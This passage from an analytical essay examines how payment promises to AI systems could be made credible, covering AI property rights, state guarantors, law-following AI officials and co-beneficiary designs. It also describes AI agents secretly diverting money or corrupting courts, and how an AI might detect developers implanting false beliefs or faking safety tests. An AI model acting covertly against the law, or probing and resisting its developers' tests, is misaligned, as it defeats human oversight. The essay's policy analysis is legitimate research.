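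People may, however, draw a line between human and AI owners. If a government confiscates an AI's savings, a family may feel no less secure about its own house. The family may also not believe that AIs have interests, and may not notice what it loses when AIs stop trading. A bill proposed in Ohio would draw such a line by declaring AI systems "nonsentient entities" and barring them from owning property or managing bank accounts, as Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* reports.

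Assadi concedes that AIs could agree to respect only other AIs' property, and that his argument fails if they would gain more than they lose by switching to that rule. Humans could likewise agree to respect only other humans' property. He answers that AIs will probably join the economy gradually, within organisations that also include humans, so the division between AIs and humans would not be a natural one for AIs to fight over. He also thinks that denying AIs rights would make that division more obvious.

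The treaties with Native American nations support the reply more than Assadi allows. He argues that removing the Cherokee hurt the United States by making other nations less willing to trust American offers and by worsening later wars. That may well be true, but the settlers who took the land seem to have worried little about their own titles. The law had put Native owners in a separate category, and expropriation was mostly limited to them.

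Assadi's argument is weakest when the first AI owners appear, because there are few of them and the state can easily identify what they own. It becomes stronger if human businesses borrow from AIs and pension funds own shares in companies that depend on AIs. An AI relying on the argument would need to know how closely its property was tied to humans' property, and whether the law already treated AI owners separately.

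### Several guarantors

Suppose three states each guarantee the whole $100 million and have the same invented chance, about 0.27, of paying if the developer fails. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one pays is 1 − 0.7264³, or about 0.62, which raises the AI's total chance of payment to about 0.85. If each state guarantees only a third, the expected payment is about $71 million, the same as with a single guarantor, but the AI is more likely to receive something.

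The three states' decisions are unlikely to be fully independent. One frightening incident could turn all three legislatures against AIs in the same month, and each state might wait for another to pay. The contract should therefore let the trustee collect the full sum from any guarantor and leave the states to divide the cost later. Each state would also have to waive immunity from both suit and seizure of its assets in a court it doesn't control. Argentina's dispute with NML Capital shows that waiving immunity from suit alone can be of little use.

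An AI would have to check whether each of the three states had approved the guarantee under its own law, and whether it had promised the whole sum or only a share. This would take more work than checking one statute, but a developer would find it harder to forge records from three countries.

### Governments with AI officials

Governments have so far acted through people, some of whom refuse unlawful orders or report them. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI argues that a government served by AI agents willing to break the law could evade legal limits more easily. In his example, two companies agree to share their profits. One company's AI creates another agent that secretly earns money and sends it to the company's shareholders. Because the money never passes through the company, its partner struggles to claim a share. The AI might also corrupt the court that hears the dispute.

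A government's AI agents could act against a trustee in similar ways. They might move assets out of a court's reach or alter the records showing that an AI had kept its side of the deal. For agreements of this kind, O'Keefe proposes that each party use only advanced AIs that follow the law and let a neutral inspector check them.

He also contributed to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey that places this idea within a wider field. It covers designing AI systems to obey the rules that would bind a human doing the same thing, and changing the law to impose duties on AIs directly. Designers would have to choose which areas of law to include. A government AI agent that obeyed criminal law but ignored the rules on public spending would be little help to a trustee. Kolt and colleagues also point out that institutions have so far given the idea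 little support.

Law-following AI agents would help protect a guarantee from dishonest officials but not from the legislature. If Congress validly repealed the guarantee, a law-following AI official would stop the payments, perhaps more promptly than a human would. An AI promisee would need to know which laws the government's agents followed and whether the inspector was really independent.

### Features suggested by the historical record

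Three other features, inferred from promises to people, might make any of these designs safer, but nobody knows whether they would work for AIs.

The first is to pay part of the reward early, in a form nobody can reverse. If the AI receives 40 of its 100 immediately and has a 0.71 chance of receiving the other 60, the promise is worth about 83 instead of 71. Argentina's depositors who collected in 2002 similarly avoided most of the later fight. But early payment is safe only for things people can check at once, such as a working security hole, and not for good behaviour over the next ten years. It also works better for an AI that wants something now than for one saving for the distant future, and developers may reasonably worry about what a misaligned AI will do with the money.

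The AI would need to confirm that the payment was real and final. A deposit into an account that a human opened for the AI might not be final, because the human could still withdraw the money. Computing time that the AI has already used is harder to take back.

The guarantee could also hold the AI's claim in assets that human savers use, such as ordinary Treasury bonds or shares in a large index fund. The government then couldn't reduce the value of those assets across the board without hurting voters. This wouldn't help if the government was willing to hurt everyone, as it was in the gold clause cases. The government might also single out the AI's holdings. Greece spared the European Central Bank losses in 2012 by moving the bank's bonds out of the debt exchange, and a state could similarly separate the assets held by an AI's trustee and impose losses only on those.

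Keeping the owner's identity secret would make it harder for the issuer to treat the AI differently from other holders, but the public has good reason to want to know what a trust for a misaligned AI owns. A contract term requiring equal treatment of all holders might be a better protection. The AI would need to verify what the trustee held and whether the terms allowed the issuer to treat one holder differently.

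The third feature gives people a share in the same promise. Social Security suggests that beneficiaries who vote can protect a payment better than its legal form does. A $100 million fund might pay 80 percent to the AI's chosen purposes and 20 percent to hospitals, whose managers and patients could lobby for it. But if the hospitals receive the AI's share whenever a court or legislature disqualifies the AI, they gain $80 million from its exclusion. The contract should require that any cut to the AI's share reduce the hospitals' share by the same proportion, so that the hospitals also lose money.

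The legislature could still pay the hospitals separately and cancel the rest. Large benefits for humans would also reduce what the AI receives, or raise the cost of the deal. The AI would need to know who the co-beneficiaries were, whether they had their own right to sue, and whether they could profit from its loss.

### Evidence that costs more to fake than the promise

An AI has to make all these checks using information that its developer may control. Researchers can implant plausible false beliefs in current models by training them on tens of thousands of invented documents. This probably costs far less than $100 million, so a developer could save a lot of money by faking the guarantee instead of honouring it.

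The AI can therefore compare the resources needed to deceive it with those needed to keep the promise. An AI that does advanced AI research may be good at this because it knows how well the methods of deception work. It could also try to plant false beliefs in a copy of itself and see whether the copy notices. A determined developer could still mislead it by faking the results of those experiments, but would have to keep many more details consistent.

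Some people who study such deals suggest leaving at least one of an AI's sources of information free from tampering, whether in its original training, later training or use. This would make it harder for safety researchers to test models in invented situations. Smaller payments are easier to verify because a developer has little reason to build an elaborate deception to avoid paying $4,000, though it might have a very strong one when the guarantee covers $100 million.
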